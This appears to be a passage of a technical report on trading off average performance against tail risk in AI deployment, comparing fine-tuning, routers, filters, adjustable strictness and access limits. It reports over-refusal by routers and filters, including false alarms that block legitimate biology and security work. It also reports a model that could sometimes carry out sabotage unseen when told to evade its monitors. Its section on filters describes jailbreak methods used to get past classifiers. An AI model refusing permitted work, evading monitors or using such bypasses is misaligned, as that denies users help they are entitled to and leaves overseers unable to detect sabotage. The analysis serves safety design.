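Even a small correlation between failures removes most of the benefit of averaging over many uses. If failures in any two uses have a correlation of ρ, the average loss over a very large number of uses varies about as much as it would over 1/ρ independent uses. At a correlation of 1%, a million uses reduce the variation no more than 100 independent ones would. By this rough calculation, B again has the lower tail loss once the correlation exceeds about 0.02%.

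Shared weaknesses do not always produce correlated failures. If a model always gives the wrong dose for one rare drug, and patients ask about that drug at a steady, known rate, the number of failures over a million uses is still predictable. The danger arises when the triggers arrive together or at an unknown rate, for example when somebody publishes a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards or a new drug becomes popular. Developers should therefore consider what could cause many copies to fail at once before they assume that a large number of uses makes the total number of failures predictable.

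### Unknown probabilities

The long-run argument also depends on developers knowing the failure rate. If severe failures occur at a rate of q for both systems, A's mean loss is 1 + 49q and B's is 2 + 8q, so A has the lower mean loss only when q is below 1/41, or about 2.4%. A test that finds 20 failures in 1,000 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. That range includes the threshold, so the test doesn't show which system has the lower mean loss.

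To see how decision rules deal with this, take just two possibilities, a rate of 1% and a rate of 3%.

| System | Mean loss if the rate is 1% | Mean loss if the rate is 3% | Highest mean loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.49 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 0.23 |
| B | 2.08 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.59 |

Someone who considers the two rates equally likely would choose A, because its average is 1.98 and B's is 2.16. The maximin rule, associated with Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose worst result is best, which is B. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the option whose largest shortfall from the best one available at each rate is smallest. A's largest shortfall is 0.23 and B's is 0.59, so the choice under this rule is A. Being cautious about unknown probabilities therefore doesn't always mean choosing the system with the better tail.

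Minimax regret is awkward because adding an option that the rule rejects can change its choice between the others. Imagine a third system with a mean loss of 4 in the 1% scenario and 1.5 in the 3% scenario. Its highest regret is 2.51, so the rule rejects it. But its low loss in the 3% scenario raises A's highest regret to 0.97 and B's to 0.74, so the rule now picks B instead of A.

Maximin doesn't have this problem, but the most extreme possibility in the set determines its choice. If developers add a failure rate of 10% to the table, A's highest mean loss becomes 5.9 and B's becomes 2.8, however implausible that rate is. Kuhn and colleagues similarly criticize robust optimization for treating every scenario in a set alike, which can make it too conservative for practical use.

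Many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mixture. Many prefer the first urn, even though they have no reason to think the second has worse odds. Kuhn and colleagues trace the theory behind DRO to this kind of preference through a 1989 model by Gilboa and Schmeidler. In that model, people judge each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study in which rhesus macaques avoided unknown odds when gambling for juice. This evidence explains why worst-case objectives appeal to people, but it doesn't show that they lead to better decisions.

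A better argument is that some probabilities have so little evidence behind them that any single estimate would be arbitrary. Developers then have good reason to compare systems over a range of probabilities, and to prefer B if it is better over most of the plausible range. They should explain how they chose the ends of that range, since the decision may depend on where those ends are set.

### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

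Probabilities are especially hard to estimate when the uncertainty is about what an AI system is trying to do. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who lets an AI decide which patients receive a treatment. The AI may want exactly what the designer wants or exactly the opposite. The designer ranks the options by

η × worst-case payoff + (1 − η) × best-case payoff

where η, between 0 and 1, expresses caution. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its information is as useful as it could be. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and its information is as useful as possible for doing harm.

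In one example, a treatment would help 400 people in a group of 900 and harm the other 500. Each treated patient counts as +1 if helped and −1 if harmed. Suppose the designer puts a weight of η = 5/8 on the AI being hostile and 3/8 on it being aligned, gives it unrestricted information, and tells it to treat 400 people. An aligned AI treats the 400 whom the treatment helps, for a payoff of 400. A hostile AI treats 400 whom it harms, for a payoff of −400. The weighted payoff is −100, so the designer would do better to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0.

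Limiting how many people the AI may treat reduces both payoffs equally. With unrestricted information, each unit of worst-case protection lowers the best-case payoff by one unit, so any designer with η above ½ should keep the AI out of the decision.

Restricting the AI's information can improve this trade-off. The designer could have the AI treat 150 people and give it only data that never identify a set of patients with less than a one in three chance of benefiting. An aligned AI still finds 150 who benefit. A hostile AI now has to include at least 50 who benefit, so its worst result is 50 − 100 = −50, and the weighted payoff is +25. If most people in a group would not benefit from the treatment, the best data can therefore clearly identify who needs it but not who would be harmed by it. If most would benefit, the reverse is true.

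Fudenberg and Liang also find that a designer should delegate to the AI most readily when the existing evidence is evenly balanced. They compare three age groups in which the treatment helps 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients. Their formulas imply that the designer should stop relying on the AI once η reaches 0.9 for the first group, about 0.71 for the second and about 0.56 for the third. In a group where the treatment rarely works, treating nobody is already a good policy, and the designer can't choose data that guarantee every treated patient a reasonable chance of benefiting.

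*Friend or Foe* models decisions, whereas a related model by Dworczak and Smolin (2026), which Fudenberg and Liang cite, concerns a person who receives advice from an AI that is truthful with a known probability. In *Friend or Foe*, the weight η is an attitude rather than a probability, so someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of misalignment still has to decide how cautious to be. The model also assumes that the decision happens only once, so no one can learn from early results, and that the AI is either perfectly aligned or perfectly hostile. Its most useful lesson is that limiting what a system can do with its information may provide more protection, for the same loss of performance, than limiting how often it acts.

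### Harm that nobody can undo

The long-run argument for maximizing the average fails if a single loss can rule out any further rounds. For example, suppose a bet triples your money with 60% probability and otherwise you lose all of it. Each round multiplies your expected wealth by 1.8. If you bet everything for ten rounds, your expected wealth is 357 times what you started with, but there is a 99.4% chance that you end up with nothing.

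Expected-utility theory does not require anyone to make these bets, because utility can level off as wealth grows. The mistake is to maximize the average gain in each round as though the rounds were separate. Likewise, if a system provides one unit of benefit a day and could run for 10,000 days, an accident on the first day that permanently ends its use forfeits nearly 10,000 units of benefit, on top of the direct damage. A loss function that counts only the direct damage understates the harm. Giving more weight to the tail or assigning the accident a larger loss can correct this. If the loss already includes the lost future benefit, irreversibility is no reason to add more weight.

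Irreversibility also matters when developers expect to learn more about how often severe failures occur. If they could repair the damage, they could start with A and switch to B if the failure rate turned out to be 3%. But switching later doesn't help people who have already been permanently harmed, so irreversible damage gives developers a reason to start with B and move to A once they have evidence that failures are rare. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. An expected-utility calculation should include this value, but a training loss that scores one answer at a time leaves it out.

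### Who bears the failures

An average also does not show who is harmed. Suppose each of the 100 cases is a different person. Compared with B, A leaves 98 people better off by 1 each and two people worse off by 40 each. The total is higher under A, but the two people could object that many small benefits to others do not justify a large loss to them.

John Rawls took this kind of complaint seriously in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. He argued that they would allow inequalities in income and wealth only if these benefited the worst-off group, and he supported this with the maximin rule. This reasoning favours system B.

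John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin gives absurd advice. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight to get there. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the dull job, however safe flying is. Harsanyi thought that people who did not know who they would be should consider themselves equally likely to be anyone. They would then choose the society with the highest average utility, which favours A. On this view, the utilities already reflect how bad it is to be one of the two people, so giving those two extra weight would count their harm twice.

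Rawls answered that he had never meant maximin as a rule for all risky decisions. He thought it suited choices in which people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face an intolerable result from any other option. The flight to Chicago does not meet the first condition, because the risk of a crash is known to be tiny. The choice between A and B does not meet it either if developers have measured the failure rates. A system that might cause an irreversible catastrophe comes closer to meeting all three, although people may disagree about how much its extra benefits matter.

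Harsanyi's example is also a weaker objection to tail averages than to maximin. If a crash is the worst result, with a probability of one in a million, CVaR at α = 5% gives it a weight of one in 50,000. A traveller who used CVaR could still take the better job if it were good enough in the other cases in the tail.

Fairness is a reason to give extra weight to severe failures when the same people keep suffering them. If the failures strike users at random, everyone faces the same 2% risk, and each user could reasonably prefer A in advance. If they always strike the same 2% of users, such as people with a rare disease, those users get nothing from A in return. The joint CVaR over all answers can be the same in both cases, so developers concerned about fairness should use the CVaR across people of each person's mean loss, or group DRO if they know which groups are at risk. Compensating the people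 harmed can also address the unfairness when money can make up for the harm, but it can't make up for a death.

### How established practice sets the balance

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim let a planner choose a number Γ of uncertain quantities that may take their worst values together, while the others stay at their expected values. For example, 100 tasks might each take between 9 and 11 minutes, with an average of 10. A plan based on the averages allows 1,000 minutes, and full protection adds 100 more. Setting Γ = 30 adds only 30 minutes, and the chance of running over is at most about 1.1% if the task times are independent and symmetric around the average. But if one software fault slows every task, the times are no longer independent and the 1.1% limit doesn't apply.

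*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, finds fault with three simple criteria for deciding how much protection regulators should demand. Giving everyone a right to a certain level of protection can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on the risk that one person may bear. Requiring the best available technology regardless of cost would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

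HSE therefore combines them in a framework with three bands. It normally rules out risks in the top band whatever their benefits. In the middle band, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE regards risks in the bottom band as broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for further action. For the risk of death, the top band begins at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, and the bottom band lies below about 1 in a million a year. The nuclear regulator, ONR, makes the same concept central to its framework.

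These limits apply to a person over a year, so developers would have to convert a failure rate per answer into an annual risk per person. If a medical assistant recommends a lethal dose once in 50,000 answers, a patient who follows ten answers a year has about a 1 in 5,000 annual risk of death, twice the limit for the public. To reach the bottom band, the failure rate would have to fall to one in ten million answers.

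HSE is stricter about deaths that happen together. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At that limit, an accident that kills exactly 50 people would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. If 10,000 neighbours each faced the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the average would be one death a year. The same concern applies to copies of a model that could all fail at once. HSE based its figure on industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

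In the middle band, operators must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, and HSE quotes a judgment that cost should count for less as the risk grows. Gross disproportion has no fixed formula, but HSE cites a rule of thumb as a starting point. For risks to workers, costs can be up to three times the benefits before they count as grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

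This test deliberately gives extra weight to severe harm. If the severe losses are injuries and the ordinary ones are expense and inconvenience, replacing A with B adds 98 units of ordinary loss and prevents 80 units of severe loss. The ratio is 1.225, well below a factor of two, so B would pass the test even though its mean loss is higher. The test also limits how far protection should go. System C has a loss of 9 in every case, so its maximum loss is lower than B's. But replacing B with C would add 7 units of loss in each of 98 cases and prevent 1 unit in each of the other two. The added loss would be 343 times the loss prevented, which is grossly disproportionate by any of these rules of thumb.

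## When is it worth fine-tuning a general system rather than filtering or restricting its use?

A developer who accepts worse average performance in return for protection still has to decide which users should get the worse answers. A general system has one set of parameters, so fine-tuning changes its answers to everyone, whether they ask for a recipe or for help growing a virus. But nearly all the danger may come from a small share of requests, such as one in a hundred. Tail-sensitive fine-tuning may then make the other 99 answers slightly worse while preventing almost no harm in them.

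Developers have five main options, which they can combine:

- They can fine-tune the model for all users.
- They can keep the ordinary model for most requests and use a small classifier, called a router, to send risky ones to a tail-tuned model.
- They can leave the model alone and filter its inputs and outputs, as Redwood did with its story generator.
- They can train a model that accepts the tail fraction α as a setting, then choose a strict α for medical advice and a looser one for fiction.
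- They can restrict the most dangerous abilities to users they have vetted.

### A break-even rule

Fine-tuning is worth its price if

uses × (fall in failure probability × harm per failure − cost per use) > fixed cost

Fine-tuning has a fixed cost for training and testing the new model. It also has drawbacks that add up with use, namely extra compute, worse answers and needless refusals. Estimates of harm should give severe failures any extra weight they deserve. Because the developer pays the fixed cost only once, the same fine-tuning can be worthwhile for a popular assistant but not for a specialist tool with few users.

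The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out fixed costs. An ordinary model fails severely once in a million uses. Fine-tuning cuts this to 0.2 failures per million and costs $0.01 per use. Over a million uses, fine-tuning costs $10,000 and prevents 0.8 failures, so it pays if each failure does more than $12,500 of harm.

Now suppose a router sends 1% of traffic to the tuned model, and this 1% accounts for 90% of the failure risk. Over a million uses, the tuned model costs $100 and prevents 0.72 failures, so using the router is worthwhile if a failure causes more than about $140 of harm. Extending the tuned model to the remaining 99% of traffic would cost another $9,900 and prevent 0.08 more failures, which is worthwhile only if a failure causes more than about $124,000 of harm.

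The table gives the total of harm and tuning costs over a billion uses.

| Harm per severe failure | Ordinary model | Router to tuned model | Tuned model for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 million | $0.13 million | $10.0 million |
| $1,000 | $1.0 million | $0.38 million | $10.2 million |
| $50,000 | $50 million | $14.1 million | $20 million |
| $1 million | $1,000 million | $280 million | $210 million |

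Both the router and tuning for all require a tuned model, so the cost of training it matters only when comparing either one with the ordinary model.

### What happens if the router misses more

Suppose a router sends a share s of traffic to the tuned model, and that traffic contains a share d of the danger. Routing is worth its cost when the harm per failure exceeds $12,500 × s/d. Using the tuned model for all traffic becomes better than routing when the harm exceeds $12,500 × (1 − s)/(1 − d). With s fixed at 1%, the thresholds are as follows.

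| Share of danger the router catches | Router pays above | Tuning for all overtakes it above |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $126 | $1.24 million |
| 90% | $139 | $124,000 |
| 50% | $250 | $24,750 |
| 10% | $1,250 | $13,750 |
| 1% | $12,500 | $12,500 |

Even a poor router beats doing nothing at fairly low levels of harm, but the more danger it misses, the lower the level of harm at which fine-tuning the system for all requests becomes the better choice. At $50,000 of harm per failure, the router is the cheapest option if it catches 90% of the danger, but fine-tuning for all requests is cheaper if it catches only half. A router that flags 1% of the traffic and catches 1% of the danger is no better than picking requests at random, so it has no advantage at any level of harm.

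Measuring how often a router misses dangerous requests takes many examples. If it catches 95 out of 100 dangerous requests in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from roughly 89% to 98%. The point at which tuning for all requests becomes better than routing could then be anywhere from about $110,000 to about $620,000. The measurement also covers only the kinds of request in the test. Attackers will look for wording that the router misses, so its catch rate will probably fall after release.

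The example also assumes that the tuned model costs the same $0.01 on every request, which is reasonable if the cost comes from extra compute or a general decline in quality. But suppose it comes entirely from needless refusals of requests that look dangerous. The 1% of requests that the router selects would then cost $1 each and the others nothing. The router would save no money, because it sends exactly those requests to the tuned model, and it would still miss 10% of the danger. Using the tuned model for every request would be better at every level of harm. Developers should therefore find out which requests the tuned model answers worse before they build a router.

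### What filters cost

Anthropic has published detailed figures for filters designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. They had a language model write examples of both kinds, then trained two classifiers on them. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway through.

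In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. But the strongest evidence of robustness comes from an earlier version that refused far more requests. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack that version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more.

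*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways attackers later got past filters of this type. One was to split a question into harmless pieces, for instance across the functions of a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble it. The other was to have the model answer with innocent-sounding code names, which mislead a classifier that reads the answer without the question. These tricks made the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

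The 2026 system checks each answer together with its question, in two stages. A classifier called a probe first checks all traffic, which takes very little compute because it reuses calculations that the guarded model has already made. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran this system silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

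This figure can't be compared directly with 0.38%, because the two come from different tests. Cunningham and colleagues' own build of the older design refused 0.073% of queries. The new system refused about a third fewer and used 96.5% less compute for its classifiers. It may also be harder to defeat. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, though there would be about a 12% chance of finding so few even if the new system were no better. Expert attackers with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

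To compare filtering with fine-tuning, suppose a filter stops 90% of severe failures in the invented example and each refusal costs a legitimate user $2. Ignoring compute costs, a filter that refuses 0.05% of requests is worth using if a severe failure does more than about $1,100 of harm. For a filter that refuses 0.38%, the threshold is about $8,400. Severe failures are so rare that even the first filter refuses about 560 requests for each one it prevents.

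These refusals also affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe was more likely than the other classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests. A system that refuses 0.05% of all requests may therefore refuse a much larger share of a chemist's.

### Sending risky requests to another model

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, routes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Opus 4.8 is an older model that lacks the reasoning ability to carry out the most dangerous requests. The protection comes from using a weaker model, not from tail-sensitive fine-tuning, so a biologist whose legitimate question goes to Opus 4.8 gets a worse answer.

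Anthropic describes the safeguards as deliberately conservative and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. It accepted this so that it could release the stronger model sooner for everything else. The break-even rule leaves out this benefit, so it undervalues the router when the alternative is a delay for all users.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's estimate that the switch happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Many of those switches were probably unnecessary. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly for everyday questions about health and education. A router that never switched would reduce them by 100%, so to judge whether the router has improved, developers also need to know how many dangerous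 requests now reach the stronger model.

False alarms can also fall because the rules have changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of that drop occurred because the company now lets users search for software flaws, though not develop ways to exploit them. That part reflects a decision to accept more risk rather than better detection of dangerous requests.

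Routing also makes a system harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, describes independent testers who could not fully assess Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, it switched to Opus 4.8 every time. Users have the same difficulty if they don't know which model answered. Anthropic at first hid some of its safeguards, which limited help with building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company then apologised, made them visible and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined them.

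### Fine-tuning for everyone

Fine-tuning for all users doesn't have to lower average performance if the previous training was poor. OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this fails. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

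OpenAI replaced this approach with safe completions, which it used in GPT-5. The model learns to give as much help as it safely can, such as general information without the operational details. During training, each answer receives

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, and a minor one gets a score between 0 and 1. A refusal can count as helpful if it gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative.

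The formula makes training respond to severity, but only up to a point. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety earns 0.45, while a completely safe answer that scores 0.4 for helpfulness earns 0.40, so training would favour the less safe answer. A completely useless refusal earns 0, the same as instructions for a weapon. Safe-completion training also maximises the mean reward, so unlike CVaR it gives no extra weight to the lowest rewards. A developer who wanted more protection could let the safety score fall below zero for the worst answers, or apply CVaR to the rewards.

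In the main controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and the other with safe completions. People compared their answers to requests about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, and rated the two equal in the rest. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower.

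Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, automated graders judged that 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. These two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may explain only part of the improvement. In the controlled comparison, the automated graders found slightly more unsafe answers from the safe-completion model on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly less severe.

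If fine-tuning improves average answers as well as the worst ones, its cost per use is negative, so under the break-even rule it is worth doing at any level of harm once there are enough uses to cover the fixed cost. These tests can't establish this for ChatGPT as a whole, because they used only safety-related prompts and don't show whether the model got better or worse at ordinary tasks such as coding.

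### Letting strictness vary by use

A model with an adjustable α lets developers apply the break-even rule to each use separately. Liu and colleagues trained small models of this kind and suggest a strict α for medical advice, legal advice and disaster management, and a looser one for casual conversation.

Suppose 10% of a billion uses are medical, where each failure does $1 million of harm, and the other 90% are creative writing, where each failure does $1,000 of harm. With the invented figures above, tuning for all uses would prevent about $80.7 million of harm and cost $10 million. Tuning for only the medical uses would prevent $80 million of harm and cost $1 million, so its net benefit would be about $8 million higher.

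This works only if the developer knows what each use is for. A hospital that buys an assistant for its doctors has a clear purpose, but the purpose is harder to tell when someone asks a general chatbot for a story in which a chemist explains how to make a poison. If users could choose α, those who wanted harmful answers would choose the loosest setting. Users might reasonably set their own level of caution when a failure would harm only them, but the developer or the organisation deploying the model should set it when others could be harmed.

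GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses a commercial version of this idea. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to allow stricter refusals for users OpenAI had flagged as potentially high-risk. For those users, Astra refuses a wider range of requests that could have both good and bad uses. OpenAI describes this as moving a refusal boundary rather than choosing α, but the practical lesson is similar. One model can treat users differently without a separate copy for each group, provided that the company can tell which users are dangerous.

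### Restricting access

Some requests are dangerous from one person and valuable from another. For example, a company testing its own defences and an attacker both need to know how to break in, and no filter that reads only the text can reliably tell their requests apart.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model with a critical level of cyber capability. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a program to show that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that this group included the US government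 and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Its Blue tier removes the filters around general models, and its Red tier provides models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often three arrangements completed a set of advanced security requests.

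| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model still refused, so OpenAI had to train another model that would help the people it had vetted. This is a disadvantage of fine-tuning a model for all users, and the cost per use may not include it. Unlike a filter, which a company can switch off for one customer in a moment, trained behavior can't be switched off unless the company planned for this in advance, as OpenAI later did with Astra's adjustable boundary.

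The special training made GPT-5.6-Cyber do worse than the general model on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributes the lower performance to shorter, less detailed reports.

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a filter independently caught 90% of the remaining 8.5%, fewer than 1% of the requests would get through. But attackers search for prompts that defeat both the model and the filter, so the two are unlikely to fail independently. It helps if they work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks.

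Restricting access hinders legitimate users who are outside the group with access or waiting to join it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including work that didn't seem related to security. By November, OpenAI had begun offering another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that the Blue tier's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

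Vetted users can still get much of the benefit when access is restricted. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, Poland's national cyber response team used the company's models to help find six flaws in the software of a widely used brand of network equipment, and the manufacturer fixed them. OpenAI is describing its own product, though, and a list of successes doesn't show how much defensive work the restrictions prevented.

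Vetting users also protects only against misuse. A model can take harmful actions that no one asked for, even when the customer is honest. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase both the risk of misuse and the risk of such actions. It requires identity checks, legal declarations and monitoring for Daybreak users, and in September it began requiring physical security keys for individual accounts, which makes the accounts harder to steal.

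### Concentrating the cost on a few actions

One objection to expensive safety measures is that a company that makes every answer much more expensive will lose customers to one that doesn't. The objection is weaker if the company spends the money only on actions that could be catastrophic. Suppose these make up 0.1% of what an AI system does, and the company spends 100 times the usual amount on each, perhaps by having several models and a person check it. The total cost would rise by only about 10%. A safety method that is too expensive for general use could therefore still be worth developing.

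The main difficulty is recognising those actions. If the company spends 100 times as much on each action it treats as potentially catastrophic, and has to treat 1% of actions that way to be sure of including the right ones, its total cost roughly doubles. At 5.5%, the share that Anthropic's probe passed to the second stage, the cost is more than six times as high. A second, more accurate check can narrow the selection. Anthropic's system ended up flagging only 0.05% of traffic, which would add about 5% to the cost. But every check can also discard a dangerous case, and the checks have to be cheap because at least one of them must examine everything.

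Anthropic's classifiers also had an easier task than screening an AI agent's actions, because questions about chemical or biological weapons have a recognisable subject. An agent's most dangerous action may look routine. The command that deletes a hospital's records may be identical to one that deletes test data, and only the contents of the database differ.

Developers can design the system so that dangerous actions are easier to recognize. Most companies give only a few employees access to the bank account, and everyone else has to ask. In the same way, ordinary AI agents could lack permission to delete records, move money or change how another AI system is trained, and would have to send such requests to a slower, more carefully tested system. The company would then need to know which permissions are dangerous, which is easier than judging every action by its content.

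This design doesn't protect against harmful information, since writing down the recipe for a poison requires no special permission. It can also miss harm that builds up through many small steps, none of which needs approval. For Astra, OpenAI monitors all uses in which the model works with tools, rather than trying to select the dangerous actions in advance. OpenAI says this takes significant compute. The monitors read Astra's written reasoning, but in tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade them, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without detection. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning less revealing than the previous model's.

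### Conditions that favour each option

Fine-tuning the model for all users makes most sense when the tuned model is nearly as good as the original, or when danger is spread through ordinary requests, so that no router can pick out the risky ones. A medical assistant that occasionally gets a dose wrong is an example of the second case, because almost any question about a drug could lead to the error. Fine-tuning for all users also makes sense when one failure would be so severe that the harm from cases a router misses would outweigh the drop in performance for everyone else.

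A router is better when the danger is concentrated in recognisable subjects and the tuned model is much slower or worse on everything else. A filter suits content that hardly anyone has a good reason to request. It is also the quickest option to update, because developers can retrain a small classifier after a new attack without changing the main model. Varying α suits companies that sell the same model for several well-defined purposes. Restricting access suits abilities with few legitimate users, all of whom the company can check, but would be impractical for something millions of people need, such as medical advice.

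Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them on their own computer, so users can leave out any filter or router the developer publishes with the model. They can also choose the loosest α, and the developer can no longer monitor them or withdraw their access. Of the five options, only fine-tuning for all stays with the parameters, and users can undo much of it with further training.

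Fine-tuning an open-weight model can still protect people who use it as released, for instance against a lethal mistake in medical advice. It offers much less protection against deliberate misuse. In the invented example, suppose three-quarters of the severe harm comes from people who would remove the tuning. The tuned model then prevents 0.2 failures per million uses instead of 0.8, and the break-even harm rises from $12,500 to $50,000 per failure. If misuse is the main danger and its harm would be irreversible, the developer's most effective safeguard is deciding whether to publish the parameters at all, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

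## How should the trade-off be reported to decision makers?

The person who approves a deployment has usually not trained the system or read the test logs. A hospital's medical director, for example, may have to choose between two systems. System A has a loss of 1 on 98% of questions and 50 on the rest, while system B has a loss of 2 on 98% of questions and 10 on the rest. The director needs to know what other options the hospital has, which patients and staff would do better or worse under each, what a loss of 50 means on a ward, and how wrong the estimates could be.

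The report should also separate measurements from value judgements. B's measured CVaR at α = 5% is about a quarter of A's, but whether that justifies a higher mean loss depends on how bad a severe failure is. The engineers who ran the tests have no special authority on that question.

### Why one score hides the decision

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five evaluations to show how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The company wants it to help users and decision-makers choose a model. An index like this is useful for a first comparison, but it isn't enough to decide whether to approve a model, because the choice of weights determines how many needless refusals count as much as one harmful answer. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two rates. A model that handles 99% of harmful requests safely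 and answers 81% of harmless ones scores 90. A model with those two figures reversed gets the same score, even though it lets through 19% of harmful requests instead of 1%.

The robot experiments by Hou and colleagues show how much can depend on the weights. In the button-pressing task, three of the seven training methods were on the trade-off frontier.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR of cost, α = 5% |
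|---|---|---|
| CPO, which limits mean cost | 20.4 | 1.46 |
| QR PPO, which predicts the distribution of costs | 18.6 | 0.42 |
| BCPPO, which avoids actions whose cost is hard to predict | 15.3 | 0.25 |

Suppose a combined score subtracts w times the CVaR from the return. CPO scores highest if w is below about 1.7, QR PPO if w is between 1.7 and about 20, and BCPPO if w is above that. A reader who saw only the final score would not know that the top method depends on the choice of w.

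Hou and colleagues report return, mean cost and CVaR separately. They plot return against CVaR with 95% intervals and mark the methods that no other method beats. Extra tables give the share of episodes within the cost limit and the gap between CVaR and that limit. They also state that each controller's CVaR is the highest cost observed. An approver needs to know this because most people would take a CVaR to be an average over many bad cases.

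### What the frontier should include

For each option, the report should give the mean loss, CVaR at several values of α, the mean loss of the worst-affected group and the over-refusal rate, all with intervals. Several values of α are needed because systems that fail differently can have the same CVaR at some of them. For example, a system E with a loss of 20.6 on 5% of cases and 1 on the rest would have the same mean as A, 1.98, and the same CVaR at α = 5% and α = 10%. A's failures are rarer and more severe, but this shows up only at α = 1%, where A's CVaR is 50 and E's is 20.6.

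Developers can get the intervals by resampling. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates every measure. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results for each measure form its interval. The method can't account for losses larger than any in the original sample, so developers should report separately how common such losses could still be.

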